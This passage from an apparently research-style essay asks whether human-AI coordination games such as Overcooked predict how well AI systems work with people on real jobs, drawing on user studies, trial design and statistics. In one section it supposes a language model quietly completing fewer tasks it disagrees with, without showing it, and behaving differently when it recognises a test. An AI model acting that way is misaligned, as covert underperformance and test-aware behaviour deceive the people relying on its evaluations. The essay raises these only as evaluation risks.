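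Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as helper and half as worker. In half of the pairs, the helper could see what the worker had built. Those pairs solved more puzzles, as in studies of human pairs. Human helpers who could see the work also used fewer words as the rounds went on.

Human pairs usually talk more when they can't see each other's work, to make up for the missing information. The human-AI pairs didn't, and they asked for clarification and corrected each other less often. When one person asked whether a piece was in the right place, GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went straight on to the next piece. It also didn't retain corrections, so one person who had told it to rotate a certain piece had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle.

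People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. When GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by ID number, some people started using the numbers too, but the model kept using long descriptions even after its partner had shortened them. The pairs' success rate didn't improve over the four rounds.

An Overcooked experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* had a similar result. Pairs of people improved from game to game, while human-AI pairs stayed at about the same level. A game can therefore show that a partnership isn't improving, at least over a short session, but Overcooked couldn't have shown the forgotten corrections because its players can't correct each other in words.

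The puzzle study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs using the same software. Many of the older studies used speech, so some of the differences may come from typing rather than from the AI. Poelitz and colleagues also stress that other models may behave differently.

### What these jobs have that Overcooked lacks

In Ju and Aral's experiment, people sent an AI partner 56% more messages than they sent a human one and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, so much of their work became giving instructions. Human pairs that had more friendly conversation produced more advertisements, while human-AI teams that exchanged more messages about the task produced better ones. These are correlations, and people whose team was doing well may have had less reason to chat. Still, an Overcooked score can't show whether an agent makes good use of instructions or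 ignores them.

Partners at work also know different things. The programmers in METR's first trial complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, and AI seemed to slow them down more on tasks they knew well. In the original Overcooked, both cooks can see everything. OvercookedV2 can hide the recipe from one cook, but it is obvious what that cook needs to know. A programmer may not realise the AI is missing information until it makes a mistake.

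People in real jobs have to spend time checking a partner's work, which Overcooked players don't because every onion in the pot is good. Becker and colleagues found that the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Some mistakes are also hard to see. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that found security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of AI-generated programs. Mondal and Bhardwaj also collected 28 cases of AI that did well on tests but disappointed in use. Because they were looking for such cases, the count doesn't show how common these cases are.

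The cost of checking can reverse the ranking of two AI systems. Suppose that a person needs $T$ minutes to do a task alone. Asking the AI and checking its answer takes $c$ minutes, and the answer is usable with probability $p$. If it isn't, the person does the task from scratch. The expected time is then

$$c + (1-p)\,T,$$

which is less than $T$ only if $p > c/T$. Take a task of 60 minutes. System A is right half the time but writes long, tangled answers that take 35 minutes to check, so the expected time is 65 minutes, longer than working alone. System B is right only 30% of the time, but its mistakes are obvious within 10 minutes, so the expected time is 52 minutes. (The numbers are invented.) A wins any test of the AI alone and B is the better partner.

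Trust also takes much longer to develop than a game lasts. Zhang and colleagues' participants met six different agents in an experiment that took a median of 34 minutes. But making the games longer might not help. The METR programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and they finished the trial mistaken about whether AI had helped. In Carroll and colleagues' study, by contrast, people worked out an agent's habits within minutes. Players notice immediately when they bump into a partner, but a programmer who spends two hours on a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

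Finally, people at work can often stop using a system, or insist on keeping it. When AI was allowed, programmers in the first trial could still ignore it, but they used it in about 84% of the tasks that the researchers checked on video. A year later, some refused to work without it. When METR invited one of the original programmers back, they replied that they would like to help, "but also I really like using AI!" These programmers liked a tool that at first made them slower. Preference also differed from performance in Siu and colleagues' study, where experienced Hanabi players disliked an agent that scored as well as its rival. People's choices are therefore weak evidence of what makes them productive. But those choices determine which systems stay in use, and Overcooked participants don't get to make them.

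### Whether the AI behaves the same in use

Using game results to predict real use also means assuming that the AI itself doesn't change between the two. This is reasonable for a typical Overcooked agent, because it is a small network that turns a picture of the kitchen into an action and has no way to represent whether the game is part of a study. A language model, however, reads a description of its situation, and its behaviour can depend on that description.

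Suppose a model completes fewer coding tasks when the instructions say they are part of a project that conflicts with values it learned in training, and it gives no sign of holding back. A company that had tested it on equally hard tasks with neutral instructions would overestimate how many of the project's tasks it would complete.

A game score could mislead in the same way. GPT-6 Astra was the best cook of the five models in DuoCook, but it may behave differently when a company asks it to help with real work.

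Coordination games are also easy to recognise as games. A language model that did so might be more considerate towards its partner because it treated the game as a graded test, or less careful because it treated the game as harmless. Either change would make its score a worse guide to its behaviour in deployment, and carelessness could make a good partner look bad. If one model recognised the game more readily than another, their ranking could also change.

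Test results can also differ from real use because companies rarely deploy a model by itself. In RealCLI, with Claude Code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best collaboration score of all 11 models, at 53.5%. With Terminus-2, it scored 14.6% and tied for last. Only the software connecting the model to the tasks and the scripted user had changed.

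## How to test whether a game predicts

The most direct test would measure how well the same agents work with people in a coordination game and in a real job. Finding agents that can do both, and testing enough of them, is harder than comparing the results.

### The agents, the job and the claim

An Overcooked agent that can only output six game actions can't be tested on a job such as answering customers' emails. Researchers could instead compare language models, which can both play a game and do office work. Or they could compare training methods, using each method to train one agent for the game and another for the job.

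The job has to be defined by its users, work and period, such as "staff at one online shop handling refund requests with an AI system for four weeks" rather than just "customer service". The outcome might be the number of requests resolved correctly per hour, counted over everyone who received the system, including those who stopped using it. If they were left out, a system that most staff abandoned could look excellent because the results would cover only the people who liked it.

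The shop would assign the systems at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways such a trial can still go wrong. A supplier may update a model halfway through, so researchers should keep the version fixed. Participants may secretly use another AI system. Colleagues may share tips or answers, in which case it is better to assign whole teams than individuals.

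Researchers also need to decide in advance which claim they are testing:

- **Level.** Before seeing any results from the shop, they publish a formula that turns game scores into predicted success rates, and say how large an error they would accept.
- **Order.** They calculate the rank correlation between the game and the job, and how much the shop would lose by choosing the game's winner (ten percentage points in the second workplace of the earlier four-agent example).
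- **Effect of a change.** They build pairs of agents that differ only in the change, and count how often the game gets the direction right. With ten pairs, coin flips would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so eight is only modest evidence.

The best existing template for the workplace half is Merali's (2025) experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. Merali registered the plan in advance and randomly assigned them one of 13 language models or no AI. Each task took about 26 minutes and paid $15, plus $15 more if an expert grader gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

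People worked about 8% faster for each year of model progress. The quality of their work did not improve with the computing power used to train the model, although the quality of the models' output alone did. The pay may have contributed to this, since work graded 7 earned no more than work graded 5. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the data could therefore have reported that a benchmark of models working alone was useful or useless, depending on whether they compared it with people's speed or their grades.

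The results also depend on the job. Merali (2024), in an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in computing power raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and sped up their work. Neither experiment included a coordination game, and a researcher paid the participants, so even this design does not test real use.

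### Why a few agents tell little

A correlation between game and job has one data point per agent, however many people take part. Fisher's method shows how uncertain it is. The first step is to convert the observed correlation $r$ into a quantity whose sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. Suppose that researchers test eight agents and observe a correlation of 0.7. Then $z$ is 0.867 and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.447. The 95% interval for $z$ is $0.867 \pm 1.96 \times 0.447$, which runs from −0.009 to 1.744. To convert each end back into a correlation, use

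$$r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}.$$

The result is an interval from about −0.01 to 0.94, so the game could be worthless or nearly perfect. More agents narrow it:

| Agents | Standard error of $z$ | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.447 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 13 (as many as Merali's models) | 0.316 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.164 | 0.50 to 0.83 |

Even these intervals are too narrow if the agents are closely related, because the method treats them as independent draws from a larger population. Testing forty agents could give researchers little more information than testing eight if the forty come from eight training methods run with five seeds each, or from five small updates of each of eight companies' models.

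### Noise and similar agents

Measurement noise lowers the correlation between agents' results in the game and on the job, just as it lowers lab-field correlations between people. Statisticians call this attenuation. If the game scores have a reliability of 0.6, the job results have a reliability of 0.5 and the true correlation is 0.8, the researchers can expect to see

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.44.$$

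They can reverse the calculation to estimate the true correlation, but a shop choosing an agent shouldn't rely on the full correction, because it will have to choose by the noisy game score. For the shop, the relevant correlation is corrected only for noise in the job results, which gives $0.44/\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.62.

Testing more people with each agent raises reliability. If the agents' true success rates have a variance of $v$, and individual people's results with the same agent have a variance of $e$, then the reliability of an average over $k$ people is

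$$R = \frac{v}{v + e/k}.$$

If the agents' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and individual results have a standard deviation of 25 points, the reliability is 0.5 with 25 people per agent and 0.8 with 100.

A study with a fixed number of people must therefore choose between testing more agents and measuring each one more precisely. Suppose that 800 employees are available, the true correlation is 0.8 and the game's reliability is 0.6. Eight agents with 100 people each would typically give a correlation of 0.55, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.91. Thirty-two agents with 25 people each would typically give a correlation of only 0.44, but with an interval from 0.11 to 0.68. The second study is better evidence that the game predicts something, despite its weaker correlation, because its interval excludes zero. Researchers who are used to adding participants until each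 average is precise would probably choose the first.

Comparing only strong agents lowers the correlation further, because the agents differ less while everything else that affects their results stays the same. If selecting agents by game score shrinks the standard deviation of those scores to a fraction $u$ of what it was, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}},$$

provided that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout. A correlation of 0.8 among all agents would be 0.55 among a group with half the spread ($u = 0.5$). Noise then does more damage too. If the agents' true success rates also become half as spread out, a reliability of 0.5 falls to 0.2.

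In the larger Hanabi experiment, including a bot that moved at random raised the correlation between score and teamwork rating from 0.20 to 0.35. Both figures are valid, but they are useful for different purposes. A shop that wants to weed out useless systems should include some in its test. A laboratory that wants to know whether its new method beats the previous best should test agents that differ in skill by about as much as those two methods do, and should expect to need many of them.

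### Correcting simulated users with real ones

Real users are expensive, and simulated users may behave differently from them. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of real results to correct a large number of simulated ones. It comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. To estimate an average, such as an agent's success rate with customers, they calculate

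$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i - f(X_i)\right].$$

The first term is the average simulated result on $N$ requests that have only a simulated customer. The second term is a correction, the average difference between the real result $Y_i$ and the simulated result $f(X_i)$ on $n$ requests that have both a real and a simulated customer.

Suppose that the shop's agent succeeds on 75% of 10,000 simulated requests. On another 200 requests, it succeeds 76% of the time with simulated customers and 66% with real ones. The estimate is therefore $75 + (66 - 76) = 65\%$. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

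$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the difference between real and simulated results, and $\sigma^2_f$ that of the simulated results. If the two disagree on 40 of the 200 requests, the margin is 6.1 percentage points. The 200 real requests alone would have given 66% with a margin of 6.6 points, so the 10,000 simulations have added very little.

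A later version of the method gives the simulations less weight when they are less accurate. Here the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin to 5.6 points. Without simulations, the shop would have needed about 280 real requests to get the same margin. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb for this version. With plenty of simulations, the number of real results needed falls by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between simulated and real results. In the example, the correlation is 0.54, so the reduction is a little under 30%.

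To choose between two agents, the shop needs to estimate the difference between them. Chen and colleagues show that when each request goes to both agents, the share of real requests saved depends on how well the simulator predicts that difference. A simulator that can identify hard requests might predict each agent's successes fairly well but still be unable to predict which agent would handle a particular request better. If its predicted differences have a correlation of only 0.2 with the real ones, it saves about 4% of the real requests.

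The savings in human data have been modest. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 from a language model. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, a gain of about 13%. In two large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%.

In robot testing, how much simulation helps depends on how well its results correlate with real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) introduced the SureSim method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They ran 60 trials both on a real robot and in simulation, then added hundreds of simulated ones. This reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% when the correlation between paired results was 0.72, and by over 20% when it was 0.59. In a third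 case the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation didn't help. Chen and colleagues' rule would suggest larger reductions in the first two cases, but SureSim gives the simulations full weight and uses more cautious intervals, which remain valid in small samples.

Saving a quarter of the trials is still worthwhile when each one takes up a robot or an employee. But nobody knows the correlation until they have collected some real results. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers with enough human data to estimate the simulator's bias reliably may already be able to answer their question from those data. A simulator that seems human still needs to be checked against real results, because high scores on existing tests of realism don't establish that it gives useful feedback on agents, according to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026).

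Zhou and colleagues already have paired data from people and simulators doing the same tasks. Researchers could use these data to correct an estimate of GPT-5.2's success rate, but not to correct a ranking of agents, because GPT-5.2 was the only agent in the study.

The corrected estimate also applies only to the people and tasks that supplied the real results. If those people are volunteers playing Overcooked, the shop gets a more precise estimate of how volunteers do in the game, not of how people do in a workplace.

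### Adding one real feature at a time

If the agents rank differently in the game and at work, a single comparison won't show why. Researchers could find out with a ladder of settings, like the series of dictator games that gradually came to resemble a request for a donation. For the shop, it might look like this:

1. Volunteers play a coordination game with the agent and can't talk to it.
2. They can send it messages.
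3. Invented refund requests replace the game's task.
4. The volunteers lose money for each wrong refund.
5. The shop's own staff replace the volunteers.
6. The requests come from real customers.
7. Staff can switch the agent off or give it only some of the requests.

If the ranking in step 3 closely matched the one in step 7, and the ranking in step 2 didn't, the shop could test future agents on invented requests and skip the game. It would also have learned that the agents' skill at the game, even with messages, didn't carry over to refunds.

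Each step needs every agent and a new group of people, so a full ladder takes several times as much testing as one comparison. Small differences between neighbouring steps will often be noise, and the gain from the last step of the donation experiment may have been noise too. Running the first and last steps, then filling in the middle only if their results disagree, would take less testing.

The order of the steps can also matter, because the effect of realism on turn-taking in the toy-car experiment seemed to depend on whether people could send messages. Researchers should test all four combinations of the two features they suspect most.

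### Proposals for testing people and AI together

Several groups proposed in 2026 that developers routinely test AI together with people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks that pit AI against people encourage companies to build replacements for workers. They want developers to test the AI alone for basic screening, use stand-ins for human teams while improving a system, and bring in real participants as it nears deployment.

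Their proposed first benchmark uses real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from open-source software projects. Participants work in one of four conditions:

1. a person alone
2. an AI alone
3. a person and an AI working together live
4. a person and an AI working together with delays.

Researchers would record how many issues participants resolve in each condition, how long that takes, and whether the code passes review. They would also check whether participants accept the AI's good suggestions and reject its bad ones. Finally, participants would solve other problems without AI before and after the session, to show whether working with the AI had made them better or worse programmers.

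The first two conditions make it possible to tell whether a team does better than either partner alone. Most of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected don't show this, because the experiments didn't test the AI alone. The fourth condition covers a way of working unlike Overcooked. A person who leaves an agent with a task for two hours needs it to ask its questions at the start, and quick reactions in a kitchen game are little evidence that it will.

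Adding a coordination game to this design would turn it into a test of the game. The AI-alone condition would then have a second use, because it could show whether the game predicts anything that general ability doesn't. Let $r_{GJ}$ be the correlation between game scores and success with people on the job, and $r_{GS}$ and $r_{JS}$ the correlations of each with the AI's solo results. The correlation that remains after allowing for solo results is

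$$r_{GJ \cdot S} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GS}\,r_{JS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GS}^2)(1-r_{JS}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{GJ}$ is 0.7 and the other two correlations are both 0.8, the partial correlation is only 0.17. The game would predict success, but developers could have skipped it and looked up the models' scores on an ordinary benchmark.

Testing many agents under the four conditions takes many participants. Eight agents would need 25 groups, three for each agent plus one for people working without AI. That last group may also be hard to fill, since many programmers in METR's second experiment didn't want to work without AI. Researchers who only want to rank agents can drop that group and assign every participant to an agent, but then they won't know whether any of the agents is better than no AI.

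Simulated shared workspaces could be a middle step between testing an AI alone and testing it with people. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026), an AI agent worked on 38 archaeology data problems, either alone or with one or two simulated colleagues. One colleague specialised in data analysis and the other in interpreting the question. They could send messages, run code and edit a shared answer without taking turns.

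Over 1,482 sessions, adding colleagues didn't by itself improve the agent's average score, which was 0.71 alone, slightly lower with either of two colleagues, and 0.63 with both. The average with both rose to 0.76 when the team first wrote down who knew what and chose who had to approve certain actions. Each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07, so the changes are suggestive at best.

A company could use such simulations to decide which arrangements are worth trying with people. They are less useful for deciding which agent to buy, because every participant was the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. Kotalwar and colleagues say the simulations need to be checked against records of real teams.

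### Cost, speed and results that go out of date

Human trials can cost from thousands to millions of dollars. At Merali's rates, 800 tasks would cost $12,000 to $24,000 in pay, not counting wages for graders and researchers. METR (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory biology, some with AI and some with only the internet. It cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. AI had no significant effect on whether novices completed all the core tasks, although models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks. Most experts had expected a different result, so they learned something from the trial that they hadn't learned from the benchmarks.

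AI companies launched four new frontier models while that trial was running. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which companies would still use to test each model between trials. A coordination game could be used the same way if it passed the check. But most of a trial's costs are fixed, and METR says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. A company that is already running a trial might therefore do better to add its new agent to the trial than to rely on a game.

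Shared tools would make these trials easier to run. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials. The remedies documented in the paper include standard task libraries and testing software with fixed versions. If researchers used the same refund tasks in several trials, they could pool the agents and reach 40 much sooner.

A more basic objection is that a result from the shop applies to one company, a few models and one month. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise treats any single study as evidence about "a specific configuration". By that standard, a field trial is only a second setting with its own peculiarities, not the truth against which to judge a game.

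The objection is strong against claims about how well agents perform, since we can infer little about next year's model from a 65% success rate with last spring's. It is weaker against claims about how agents rank, since they could keep their order while all of them improve or the customers become more demanding. But the correlation between game scores and job performance can also vary between workplaces. If the true correlation averages 0.6 across workplaces with a standard deviation of 0.2, even a perfect study of one workplace leaves a wide range of plausible values for the next. Testing 20 agents at each of five workplaces would therefore be more useful than testing 100 at one.

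Researchers could use older models to work out how performance in the game relates to performance on the job, publish predictions for unreleased models, and check how accurate those predictions are after release. Users will also change as they get used to AI or become wary of it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much AI helps people do harm, asks funders to pay for checks on stand-in tasks and for studies that follow users across several generations of models. Those studies could also show how long a game's predictions stay accurate before they need retesting.
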